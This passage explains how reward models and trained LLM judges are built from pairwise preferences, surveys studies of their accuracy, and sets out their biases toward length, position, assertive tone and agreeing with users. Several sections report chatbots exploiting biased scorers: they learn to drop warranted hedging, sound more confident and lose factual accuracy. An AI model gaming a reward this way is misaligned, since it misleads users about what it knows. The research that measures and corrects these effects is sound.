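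Majority preferences can form a cycle, for example when most raters prefer text A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a scorer can match the majority on every pair only if there are no such cycles, and that checking every set of three texts is enough to tell whether there are any.

Passing these tests doesn't make the scores valid. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that a consistent preference for familiar formats or concise answers fits the model perfectly. The scorer then learns that preference as if it were quality.

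### Margins and groups of texts

Some developers require a minimum lead by subtracting a margin m from the gap:

−log σ(r(better) − r(worse) − m)

With a margin of 1, the updated travel posts have an effective gap of 0.3 and a loss of 0.554 instead of 0.241, so training keeps pushing their scores apart. The margin can be the same for every pair or depend on how strongly the labelers preferred one text. For instance, if they rated two answers 5 and 2, the margin might be 3.

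In tests for *Llama 2* (2023), a margin made the scorer more accurate on pairs with a clear difference in quality, but it pushed the scores toward two extremes. The developers of Llama 3 dropped the margin because its benefit shrank as they added data. Like a margin, probability labels use information about the strength of a preference, but they don't force every gap between scores to be wide.

Another option is to compare one good text with several bad ones at once. The loss, often called InfoNCE, is

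−log [exp(r(good)) / (exp(r(good)) + Σ exp(r(bad)))]

With one bad text, this loss is the same as the pairwise loss. Suppose the good text scores 1.5 and three bad ones score 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5. The good text gets a probability of 0.50, and the bad text that scores 1.0 receives about 60% of the total downward push. Training is efficient because it concentrates on the bad text that is hardest to tell from the good one.

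Pushing hardest on bad texts with high scores also makes labeling mistakes more harmful. A good text wrongly marked as bad will probably have a high score, so it gets the largest push. *Building Better Encoder-only Cross-Encoders* (2026) found this sensitivity in models that rank search results. The usual training set for these models contains many relevant passages without a "relevant" label, and treating them as bad examples made the rankings worse.

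What such a scorer ends up measuring depends on the bad texts. According to a proof in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), the ideal score for text d and query q is

log [p_good(d | q) / p_bad(d | q)] + C(q)

This compares how often the text occurs among the good examples with how often it occurs among the bad ones. The constant C(q) can differ between queries, so scores for different queries may again not be comparable. More importantly, any property more common in the good examples raises the score. If the good examples are tidier than the bad ones, the scorer will give tidier texts higher scores, whether or not tidiness is related to relevance.

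When labelers rank a group of answers to a prompt, developers can split the ranking into pairs. A ranking of 4 answers produces 6 pairs, and a ranking of 9 produces 36. Many of these pairs share an answer, and scattering them through the training data led to overfitting in InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. Its developers kept each prompt's pairs together and averaged their losses, which also stopped prompts with many answers from dominating the training.

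### Where the pairs come from

Human choices are the most direct source of labels for the pairs, but they are expensive and reflect whatever the labelers noticed. Llama 3's labelers sometimes also edited the answer they had chosen, which gave a ranking of three answers (edited best, then chosen, then rejected). Llama 3's developers removed samples whose answers were too similar.

A language model can label far more pairs than human annotators can for the same money. The scorer then learns the model's preferences, including any bias toward long or assertive responses.

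Developers can also make pairs without a judge. They can assume that a stronger model's answer is better than a weaker one's, or pair a good text with a copy they have damaged on purpose, for example by deleting the evidence for a claim. *IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used both methods, along with LLM labels, peer reviews and citation counts, to train a scorer for research ideas.

The InfoNCE result suggests that a scorer trained on these automatic pairs can learn to separate strong models from weak ones by their style, and damaged texts from intact ones by traces of the damage, such as an abrupt transition. It would then do well on new pairs made in the same way and badly on ordinary texts. Damaged pairs are still useful because the developer knows exactly which quality changed. Mixing pairs from different sources makes it less likely that one shortcut works for all of them.

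### How position bias gets into the labels

A scorer rates one response at a time, but the LLM that labels its training pairs usually reads two responses together, so the labels can depend on which response comes first. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), an LLM labeler agreed with human choices 63.0% of the time when the response humans preferred came first and 69.3% when it came second. Whether this bias harms the scorer depends on how the developer ordered the responses in each pair.

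Suppose a labeler adds 0.8 to the log-odds of choosing the first answer, and the developer always puts the new model's answer before the old model's. If the answers are equally good, the new model wins 69% of the time. The scorer isn't given the order of the answers, so it learns to associate those wins with whatever distinguishes the new model's writing, and may score that style up to 0.8 points higher.

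If the order is random, no style is in the favored slot more often than any other, so the bias acts mostly as noise. It makes the learned gaps too small, for the same reason that averaging two orders understates a lead, but it doesn't favor either model.

Labeling every pair in both orders removes the noise from the choice of order, so two equally good texts get an average label of exactly 0.5. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early study of scorers trained on LLM labels, used this method. Training on the average of the two labels is equivalent to training on both separately, because the loss is linear in the label p.

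Position bias cancels only if it is equally strong in both orders. Suppose a labeler adds 1.0 to the first answer's score when the longer answer comes first, but only 0.2 when the shorter one does. If the answers are equally good, the longer one wins with probability 0.73 in one order and 0.45 in the other, an average of 0.59, so the scorer will learn a preference for length.

### Edu-QuRating from comparisons to scores

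The Edu-QuRating pipeline adapts the one in *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), which was designed to select good training text for language models from a collection far too large to grade with an LLM. *QuRating* used GPT-3.5-Turbo to compare 250,000 pairs of texts for each of four qualities, in both orders, and trained a small scorer on the results. The scorer predicted more than 93% of the judge's preferences on unseen pairs.

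They chose comparisons after a test in which GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked ten documents by writing style. Kendall's correlation with the researchers' own ranking was 0.79 when the model compared documents in pairs and 0.61 when it scored them from 1 to 10. This is weak evidence because the test used only ten documents and an old judge, and whole-number scores often tie.

Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-QuRating*, applied the method to educational web pages in September 2026. Their main scorer gives each text six scores: overall education level, suitability for primary school, suitability for secondary school, factual accuracy, engagement and pedagogical structure. The process had four steps:

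1. The researchers sampled 200,000 documents from a large collection of educational web pages and cut excerpts of at most 512 tokens.
2. GPT-4.1-mini read two excerpts with a rubric for one criterion and chose between them, in both orders. The researchers used its probabilities for "A" and "B" as the label. On 500 test samples, these differed from the results of repeated sampling by less than 0.03 on average and needed a twentieth of the calls.
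3. They trained two language models on about 200,000 labeled pairs, using the loss for probability labels.
4. The better scorer then graded documents one at a time. It split each document into chunks of 512 tokens and averaged the chunks' scores.

Garrod and colleagues tested the scorers on 50,000 unseen pairs per criterion. Each scorer graded the two texts in a pair separately, and the higher score counted as its choice. The scorer built from Sheared-LLaMA (1.3 billion parameters) matched GPT-4.1-mini's preference 89.5% of the time, and the one built from Gemma 3 (4 billion) matched it 91.7% of the time. Neither fell below 86% on any criterion.

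These figures measure agreement with GPT-4.1-mini, the judge that supplied the labels, not with people. If the judge mistakes a confident tone for factual accuracy, a scorer that copies the mistake gets a higher figure. The test does show that scoring each text separately can reproduce most of the verdicts the judge reached by reading two texts together.

On about 15,800 other educational materials labeled by school level, the scores for education level had a correlation of 0.62 with the labels. This is outside evidence for one criterion, but it provides little evidence about accuracy or engagement. The accuracy scores for preschool materials fell into two clusters. The researchers think this may reflect fairy tales, for which a low accuracy score matters little.

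Beyond 200,000 pairs, extra data hardly helped the smaller scorer:

| Training pairs | Lowest loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.307 |
| 100,000 | 0.264 |
| 200,000 | 0.245 |
| 300,000 | 0.245 |
| 400,000 | 0.244 |

Even a perfect scorer would have a loss of 0.50 on a pair with a label of 0.8, so the loss could never have reached zero, and part of the remaining 0.245 comes from the judge's uncertainty.

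The scorer's main advantage was how little compute it needed. It graded 322 million documents, which form about 52 quadrillion possible pairs, in about 72 hours on 32 GPUs.

Garrod and colleagues then kept the documents that were above the median for accuracy, engagement and structure, which left 16% of the total. Using a median avoids the missing zero point, because a document only has to score higher than half of the others, but a document above the median for accuracy may still be inaccurate. A small language model trained on a mixture that included the kept documents averaged 39.0% on nine benchmarks, compared with 38.1% for one trained on the usual data, but the researchers trained only one model on each mixture.

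The scores also served as rewards for training a chatbot. A separate LLM judge compared the trained chatbot's answers with the original model's. It preferred the trained chatbot's answers for teaching quality in 77.7% of comparisons, but for following instructions in only 40.5%. The rubrics covered teaching quality but not whether a text did what the user had asked, so the reward did not discourage the chatbot from drifting away from the request.

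### Essay scoring in LCES

A scorer can also be very small. *LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) graded student essays with a scorer trained without human marks. An LLM judge compared 5,000 pairs of essays in both orders, with ties allowed, and a pair was labeled 0.5 unless the same essay won both times. An existing model converted each essay into a list of numbers, and a two-layer network learned to turn that list into a score.

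The table shows results for TOEFL11, a set of essays by learners of English that human raters marked low, medium or high. The agreement figures are quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by an order swap | Agreement, direct scoring | Agreement, LCES without order correction | Agreement, LCES with order correction |
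|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 51.4% | 0.133 | 0.510 | 0.536 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.0% | 0.170 | 0.588 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 0.021 | 0.628 | 0.633 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.5% | 0.122 | 0.664 | 0.658 |
| GPT-4o | 17.0% | 0.238 | 0.648 | 0.645 |

Correcting for order made little difference, even for Mistral, which changed half of its verdicts when the order changed. This is expected when pairs are ordered randomly, because position bias then acts as noise and the network averages over thousands of labels.

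The large advantage over direct scoring needs more caution. Kappa falls when a judge is too harsh or too lenient, even if it ranks the essays well. LCES stretches its scores so that the worst essay gets the lowest mark and the best gets the highest, which corrects much of this harshness or leniency. Direct scoring that grades several traits and combines the results reached 0.532 with GPT-4o and 0.594 with Mistral, and it beat LCES with Mistral. Comparison probably helped, but part of the gap comes from the weakness of the simplest scoring prompt.

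LCES also worked on essays that had never been in a comparison. Shibata and Miyamura trained the network on comparisons among 90% of the essays and had it score the other 10% one at a time. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, agreement was 0.641, versus 0.658 when the scored essays had been in the comparisons. On ASAP, a set of essays by American school students, the figures were 0.629 and 0.630.

The network also needed fewer comparisons than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, because it read the essays and could apply what it learned from one to others like it. It did better at every number of comparisons tested, from 50 to 10,000.

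The marks still depend on the set of essays. Even if a class contains no weak essays, LCES gives the worst one the lowest mark. A teacher who needs grades on an absolute scale would have to mark some of the essays by hand to set that scale.

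## How well trained scorers perform, and which biases they keep

A trained scorer's accuracy depends on how closely the training pairs match the texts it later grades, and the scorer can learn any bias those pairs contain.

### A scorer for research ideas

Research ideas are a hard test because it can take years to find out whether one is any good. Xin and colleagues used the later fate of papers as evidence. A language model reduced each paper to a short proposal, with a research question, motivation, method and experiment plan but no results. The researchers then trained two scorers, built from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on 19,670 pairs of proposals:

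- 8,697 pairs set an accepted conference paper against a rejected one from the same field.
- 5,487 set a paper against a less cited one on a similar topic from the same period.
- 5,486 were synthetic, such as a human idea against a language model's idea, or an idea against one deliberately made less novel or less feasible.

The test used newer papers and 100 pairs for which two experts chose the better idea. The table shows the percentage of pairs each grader got right, counting a tie as half right.

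| Grader | Accepted vs. rejected | More vs. less cited | Human vs. LLM idea | Two LLM ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IdeaReward (Qwen3 8B) | 67.8 | 72.4 | 98 | 94 |
| IdeaReward (Llama 3.1 8B) | 67.3 | 70.3 | 100 | 91 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, prompted | 62.8 | 57.6 | 81 | 91 |
| GLM-5.2, prompted | 60.6 | 58.1 | 68 | 78 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 58.0 | 58.8 | 79 | 82 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (general scorer) | 50.4 | 47.3 | 21 | 71 |

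IdeaReward beat the best prompted judge by 5 points on acceptance and almost 14 on citations. Its accuracy is still modest, although the labels are imperfect too. Two researchers who ranked a sample of the proposals without knowing what had happened to the papers agreed with the outcome on 88% of the acceptance pairs and 84% of the citation pairs.

The scorer format alone gives no advantage. Eight general-purpose reward models, some of which compare two texts, were right between 44% and 52% of the time on acceptance and citations, about the same as guessing. They also mostly preferred the language model's idea to the human one. IdeaReward's lead therefore comes from its training data.

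Ties also explain some of the lead. The prompted judges scored each proposal separately, and Xin and colleagues report that graders limited to whole-number ratings often tied on more than 40% of pairs. IdeaReward tied on about 1% or less. If GPT-5.5 tied on half of the acceptance pairs, its 58.0% would mean it was right on 66% of the others. Taking the mean of each judge's score distribution might have narrowed the gap, but the researchers didn't try this.

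### How closely the test matched the training

Most of the training pairs were made in nearly the same way as the test pairs. No paper appeared in both sets, and the training papers were older, but the same procedure extracted the proposals, matched them by field or topic, and used acceptance or citations to measure quality. One small difference was that test pairs needed a gap of at least 0.5 between the average reviewer scores of the accepted and rejected papers, while training pairs had no minimum gap.

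This favors IdeaReward, which was trained on thousands of examples labeled by the test's criteria, while the prompted judges had only a general reviewing prompt. The comparison is fair for predicting acceptance or citations, but it is weaker evidence that IdeaReward is better at recognizing good ideas. The skill gained from such training can be narrow. SciJudge, an earlier model trained on citation data, got 60.6% on citations, the best result among IdeaReward's rivals, but 51.6% on acceptance.

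The near-perfect results on human and LLM ideas need the most caution. In 826 of the training pairs, the researchers labeled the human idea as better by rule, and they used shared prompts to generate LLM ideas for training and testing. To test whether the scorers were only detecting human authorship, they collected 60 pairs in which the LLM's idea was better. A grader that always preferred the human idea would get 0% on these pairs, but the two scorers got 72% and 77%, so they had learned more than authorship. The drop from 98% or more suggests that authorship still helped them, unless these pairs were harder for some other reason.

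In the most independent test, IdeaReward and several other graders each chose the best of seven new ideas on each of 60 topics, and two experts compared the choices. IdeaReward's choice beat GPT-5.5's on 19 topics, lost on 11 and tied on 30, a lead that could easily be chance (p = 0.20). It beat GLM-5.2's on 22, lost on 10 and tied on 28, which is borderline (p = 0.05). These results suggest, but don't establish, that IdeaReward is better than a strong prompted judge on ideas that didn't come from papers.

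### Whose preferences a scorer learns

Acceptance and citations combine many people's opinions. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate scorer for each of five raters: two PhD researchers and three language models. Each rater graded the same 2,000 research ideas, five for each of 400 requests.

The training used these ratings directly, so nobody had to label pairs. For the ideas that answer one request, the method turns the ratings y into target probabilities:

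p_j = exp(y_j / T) / Σ_k exp(y_k / T), with T = 0.5

The scorer's outputs go through the same formula, and the loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. With only two ideas, this is the same as training on a pair with a probability label. For example, ideas rated 1 and 0 give a target of 0.88 for the first. A second, smaller term in the loss pulls the outputs toward the ratings, which gives the scores a meaningful zero point that training on pairs alone can't provide.

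The table shows how often each scorer put two ideas in the same order as a given rater, on 80 requests kept out of the training data. It leaves out pairs that the rater scored as equal or nearly equal.

| Rater to predict | Trained on GPT-5.6 Terra | Trained on Gemini 3.7 Flash | Trained on Claude Haiku 4.5 | Trained on PhD 1 | Trained on PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | **77.4%** | 76.0% | 76.8% | 67.3% | 59.9% |
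| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83.6% | **91.9%** | 91.3% | 71.1% | 60.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.7% | 90.7% | **91.7%** | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| PhD 1 | 67.1% | 60.5% | 54.4% | **76.6%** | 74.7% |
| PhD 2 | 62.0% | 53.0% | 45.8% | 74.6% | **80.0%** |

The scorer trained on each rater's own ratings predicted that rater best, but the largest differences are between people and language models. The scorer trained on Haiku's ratings predicted the second researcher's preferences worse than guessing would. A scorer trained on a language model's labels may therefore poorly predict what its human users prefer. Some of this gap may instead come from a literature review that only the scorers trained on language models' ratings were given.

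The evidence for individual taste is weaker. Among the language models, the matching scorer led the next best by only 0.5 to 1.0 points. Each scorer's training also stopped at the point where it best predicted its own rater on these same 80 requests, which gives the matching scorer a small advantage. That could explain leads this small, but probably not the second researcher's 5-point lead.

### Length, doubt and agreement

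A scorer can predict its labels well and still reward the wrong features. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for such biases in five reward models. Four are recent and score near the top of a standard leaderboard, and the fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa.

In a test for length bias, each scorer received wrong and correct solutions to school math problems. The correct solutions averaged 171 words in their original form and 477 in a padded version. A scorer without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded.

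Another test added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers. A third used only questions the scorer had answered correctly, then had the user suggest a wrong answer.

| Scorer | Prefers short correct solution | Prefers long correct solution | Accuracy lost when correct answer is hedged | Agrees with user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
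| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |

The old scorer favored long solutions, while all four newer ones gave them lower scores. The newer scorers' developers had tried to remove the preference for length from the training data, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can create the opposite bias. Some of the lower scores may be deserved, since a small language model wrote the padded versions and may have added mistakes.

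Penalizing doubt can make a chatbot's answers less honest. A chatbot trained with such a scorer can score higher by dropping "I'm not sure", even when doubt is warranted. The scorers also preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged ones in nearly every case.

Fein and colleagues report a subtler bias toward or against the style of particular language models. They measured how typical each answer was of one model's writing, compared with that of nine others, and correlated this with the answer's score. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. This test can't separate style from quality, because if one model tends to write better answers, text that resembles its writing should score higher.

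### A different kind of position bias

The same study also reports position bias, but of a different kind from the one a scorer avoids by reading one text at a time. Here, "position" means an option's place in a list inside the question. For example, the scorer might read a question with four options, A to D, followed by the reply "The answer is B. Jupiter." It scores a reply for each option separately. The researchers then moved the correct option to another place in the list and scored the replies again.

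Accuracy depended on where the correct option appeared in the question. On math questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from 7.6 points for one Skywork scorer to 27.7 for DeBERTa. DeBERTa favored the last option, while the newer scorers favored the first over the last. The effect also appeared when the question listed its options in a sentence, without letters.

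This weakness matters most when users ask a scorer to grade choices from a list. But moving an option changes the text the scorer reads, so the result doesn't contradict the claim about answers scored separately.

### Judges and scorers on the same biases

Few studies test prompted judges and trained scorers on the same material. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests both for nine biases, and tests prompted judges alone for three more. For most of the nine, a language model rewrote both answers in a pair, adding an irrelevant feature to the worse one and reducing it in the better one. A second model checked that the better answer was still better. The measure is the share of a grader's correct verdicts that became wrong after the edit.

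The table gives these shares for some of the graders. The last column is a simple average over the nine biases covered for both judges and scorers, because the study's own overall figures include three more biases for judges.

| Grader | Length | Formatting | Assertive tone | Agreeing with user | Gender cue | Race cue | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 8.1% | 10.3% | 12.7% | 9.0% |
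| o4-mini, prompted | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 18.9% | 25.5% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 41.2% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 26.9% | 21.7% | 29.5% | 21.7% |
| Skywork V2 scorer, Qwen3 8B | 12.5% | 22.2% | 7.0% | 10.5% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 11.9% |
| Skywork V2 scorer, Llama 8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 13.7% | 15.2% | 21.1% | 12.0% |
| AllenAI scorer, Llama 8B | 38.2% | 35.2% | 20.7% | 19.8% | 32.5% | 39.3% | 24.4% |

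The best scorers were about as resistant as good prompted judges, but no more resistant than the best of them. The two rows for Qwen3 8B are the most informative because both graders started from the same family of small models. The Skywork scorer's average was a little over half the prompted judge's. Training on a large, carefully filtered set of pairs seems to have helped, although some of the prompted judge's changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The AllenAI scorer shows that training on pairs doesn't guarantee resistance.

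Three biases applied only to the prompted judges. Each depends on a prompt that contains both answers, so none can affect a scorer in the same way. The first was position. Putting the worse answer first changed between 8% and 53% of the judges' correct verdicts. The other two were a claim that most people prefer a particular answer, and a phrase between the answers that made the second look like a correction of the first.

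The gender and race figures are harder to interpret. The researchers put a statement such as "I am a woman" before the better answer, and a grader may mark the answer down because the statement is off topic, whatever gender or race it mentions. Testing a neutral but equally irrelevant sentence would have separated this effect from gender or race bias.

The length results also look inconsistent with those of Fein and colleagues. The AllenAI scorer often switched to the longer, worse answer here, but it penalized long solutions in the math test. Its response to length probably depends on the task. If so, a single correction for length could help on one kind of request and hurt on another.

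### How a correlation becomes a bias

These biases don't require any labeler to want long or confident answers. Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in 70% of the training pairs, perhaps because thorough answers tend to be long. When the scorer can't tell which answer is better, its best prediction is that the longer one wins 70% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry loss, that corresponds to a score gap of

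ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

in favor of the longer answer. If the scorer could see quality perfectly and length added no information, it would have no reason to use length. Such shortcuts should therefore have the most influence where quality is hardest to see.

By the same calculation, filtering can overcorrect. If the developer filters the data until the longer answer wins only 40% of these uncertain pairs, the best gap is −0.41, and the scorer learns to penalize length. Even a 50% win rate overall would leave a problem if longer answers won most of the travel questions and lost most of the math questions.

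A scorer can learn to favor other features the same way. Correct answers are often stated plainly, so a confident tone predicts winning. Users' suggestions are often right, so agreeing with the user also predicts winning. Removing every pair in which the winner has one of these features would remove useful information, because the features are connected with quality in many texts.

### Contrast pairs

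One fix is to add training pairs that break the link between an unwanted feature and quality. Zhou and colleagues kept the good answer to each request and had GPT-4o write a new wrong answer that looked plausible and had one of the unwanted features. They then used the InfoNCE loss to train scorers to score the good answer above both the original bad answer and the new one.

| Scorer and training | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, edited pairs | Correct verdicts lost | JudgeBench |
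|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary pairs | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with contrast pairs | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary pairs | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with contrast pairs | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% | 56.6% |

The share of correct verdicts lost fell by about two thirds. Scores on JudgeBench, a general test of judging, also fell by 3 to 4 points, but scores on three other general benchmarks rose slightly. The ordinary scorers were trained with a different loss function, so the new pairs may not explain all of the improvement. In the same study, training a comparison judge with reinforcement learning on similar pairs reduced the share of correct verdicts it lost from 20.7% to 10.8%.

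In the accuracy columns, both retrained scorers did 5 to 6 points better on the edited pairs than on the originals. A scorer that ignored the added features should do equally well on both, so these two may have learned to treat bold text or an assertive tone as a sign of a bad answer. For the style features, that rule works in both the training data and the test, because the new wrong answers always have the feature. The edits may also have made the worse answers worse.

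Testing pairs in which the better answer has the feature would distinguish between these explanations. For training, it would be safer to put the feature in the better answer as often as in the worse one, so that neither rewarding nor penalizing it helps the scorer pick the better answer.

### Corrections inside the scorer

Retraining is expensive, so some researchers change an existing scorer's internal numbers instead. Fein and colleagues used contrast pairs to find a direction that represents length. They averaged the scorer's final list of numbers, h, over long correct solutions and over short ones, then took the difference and scaled it to length 1. The correction removes this direction, p, from every text the scorer grades:

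h' = h − (p · h)p

If w is the vector of weights in the scorer's output layer, this subtracts (p · h)(w · p) from the score. The texts furthest along the "long" direction lose the most if the scorer rewards length and gain the most if it penalizes length, so the same method works for both biases.

The length correction raised the AllenAI scorer's accuracy on long correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy on short ones stayed at about 82%. DeBERTa's accuracy on long solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, because it had only been choosing the longer text, not solving the task. A similar correction removed nearly all of the average penalty for hedging. Averaged over the scorers, accuracy on a broad benchmark fell only slightly after the length correction, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

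However, the method failed for the bias toward agreeing with the user. Reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones, which suggests that the scorers represent the two similarly. Fein and colleagues also think the scorers' response to particular models' styles is too complex for a single direction to capture.

Shinoda and colleagues made a finer correction for five style features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks. They found the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly, positively or negatively, with each feature and fixed them at their median values, which changed less than 2% of the neurons. In the example about autumn leaves, this put the correct answer ahead of the one with the invented hormone.

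The researchers present the method as a way to avoid the trade-offs of a length penalty, but it usually had little effect on accuracy. With the FsfairX scorer, accuracy on pairs where the better answer was shorter went from 77.9% to 78.0%. A simple penalty per character raised it to 85.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on pairs where the better answer was longer. The method avoids a trade-off partly because it changes so little. However, when the researchers used the scorers to choose training data for chatbots, the chatbots' win rates rose by 1.5 to 2.7 points in three of four cases.

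Stronger corrections can reverse a bias. Another method estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts that trend. On RM-Bench, it raised FsfairX's accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% on pairs where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, but lowered it from 88.4% to 59.6% on pairs where the better answer did. Overall accuracy barely changed, so the reversal can't be seen from that figure alone.

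### When one correction strengthens another bias

Biases can also offset each other, so removing one may make a scorer's choices worse. Suppose a scorer adds a bonus for length and another for confidence:

| Answer | Quality | Length bonus | Confidence bonus | Score | Score without length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, hedged and correct | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Short, confident and wrong | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

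The original scorer picks the correct answer, but after the length correction, the confidence bonus makes the wrong answer win. A chatbot trained on the corrected scores then learns to sound confident. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) named this shift in *Reward Bias Substitution* and looked for it in a real training run.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small chatbot, Llama 3.2 3B, to score higher on one of the Skywork scorers, using three penalties for length. As intended, the largest penalty shortened the average answer to 170 tokens, from 204 with no penalty. But the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have counted the penalty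 as a success.

Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and a scorer that already marks down expressed doubt discourages it further. This explains the rise in confidence well. Accuracy may also have fallen because shorter answers leave less room to work through a question. The researchers also used a fixed penalty that they hadn't matched to the scorer's actual length bias. With no penalty, training left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty may have been too strong for a mild problem.

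Ordinary benchmarks can miss the shift because they use a fixed set of answers. A chatbot trained on the corrected scores will write different answers, in which other biases may matter more. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no statistic from a fixed set can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The outcome also depends on the chatbot trained with the scorer, and the fixed answers may not show how that chatbot will change.

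Subtracting the length trend from the scores of five scorers cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to many requests were pooled. Among answers to the same request, however, the four recent scorers now favored shorter ones, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. For a user who picks the best of several answers to one request, only the bias among those answers matters.

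A review of 30 published corrections found that none came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. It recommends using the corrected scorer to select answers or train a chatbot, then measuring the new answers' accuracy, length, confidence and agreement with the user. This test can rule out a shift only among the features it measures.

Gu and colleagues trained an idea generator to raise its scores from the scorer trained on GPT-5.6 Terra's ratings, while a separate judge deducted points for faults such as invented findings and recycled ideas. When they removed the judge and kept the scorer, Terra preferred the full system's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons. This suggests that the scorer alone was a poor guide to Terra's preferences once a model was training to raise its scores.

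## Trained judges that still read both answers

A scorer that reads one text at a time has to reduce each text to a number before the texts can be compared. If two proofs differ in only one step, a judge that sees both can focus on that step, work out which version is right, and explain its choice. Some researchers therefore train judges to compare two texts directly.

However, the order of the answers can matter again. A trained comparison judge computes a function g(A, B) of the whole prompt. Unlike the difference between two separate scores, g doesn't have to change sign when the answers are swapped. Combining the results from both orders enforces the sign change, but training can only make it more likely.

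### A right and a wrong judgment for each pair

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, trained a judge called Con-J, short for "contrastive judgments". They started from Qwen2 7B, an ordinary chat model, and a set of preference pairs labeled by people. The judge reads a question and two answers, writes a short explanation, and then gives the number of the better answer. The training has four steps:

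1. The untrained model judges each pair eight times, with random sampling, so that its verdicts can differ.
2. The model also receives two prompts that reveal a verdict. One tells it that the first answer is better and asks for the reasons, and the other tells it the same about the second answer.
3. A program checks all the judgments against the human label. It pairs judgments that have the right verdict with judgments that have the wrong verdict or no clear one.
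4. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to favor the right judgment in each of these pairs.

The second step is there because the model often gives the same verdict all eight times, which leaves nothing to contrast. When given the verdict, the model can produce one right and one wrong judgment for any pair.

For a right judgment j⁺ and a wrong one j⁻, the DPO loss is

−log σ(η log [π(j⁺) / π₀(j⁺)] − η log [π(j⁻) / π₀(j⁻)])

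Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a judgment, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and η sets how strongly the ratio π/π₀ affects the loss. This is the loss for a trained scorer with η log(π/π₀) in place of the score. At the start, the ratio is 1 for both the right and wrong judgments, and the loss is 0.693. If training makes the right judgment four times as likely as before and the wrong one a quarter as likely, then with η at 0.5 the loss falls to 0.223.

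Ye and colleagues trained separate judges for creative writing, on about 120,000 preference pairs, and for math and code, on about 50,000 pairs each. They also trained two scorers on the same data from the same starting model. One read a single answer at a time, and the other read both answers and produced one number for the pair. The table shows accuracy on unseen pairs.

| Grader | Creative writing | Math | Code |
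|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 55.6% | 74.8% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2 7B, prompted | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2 7B, trained only to imitate right judgments | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Con-J without the revealed verdicts | 61.3% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
| Con-J | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| Scorer that reads one answer | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |
| Scorer that reads both answers | 69.2% | 84.6% | 69.6% |

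Con-J clearly beat the scorers only on creative writing. On math and code, its lead was less than a point and not statistically significant. Reading both answers didn't help the scorer, so this can't explain Con-J's advantage on creative writing.

Training a model to imitate correct judgments achieved almost nothing. Ye and colleagues explain this with the example of "answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2" and the same sentence with the numbers swapped, each of which could be correct for a different pair. A model that imitates such sentences mostly learns their wording, which is the same whichever answer is better. Contrasting a correct judgment with a wrong one of the same pair makes the model learn mainly from the part that differs.

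The training treats the human labels as correct, but some of them are wrong. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, includes a question asking for the date 30 days before August 12, 2021. The judge preferred the answer July 13 to July 12, and that version lists this as an error, although July 13 is correct.

### Training on biased pairs

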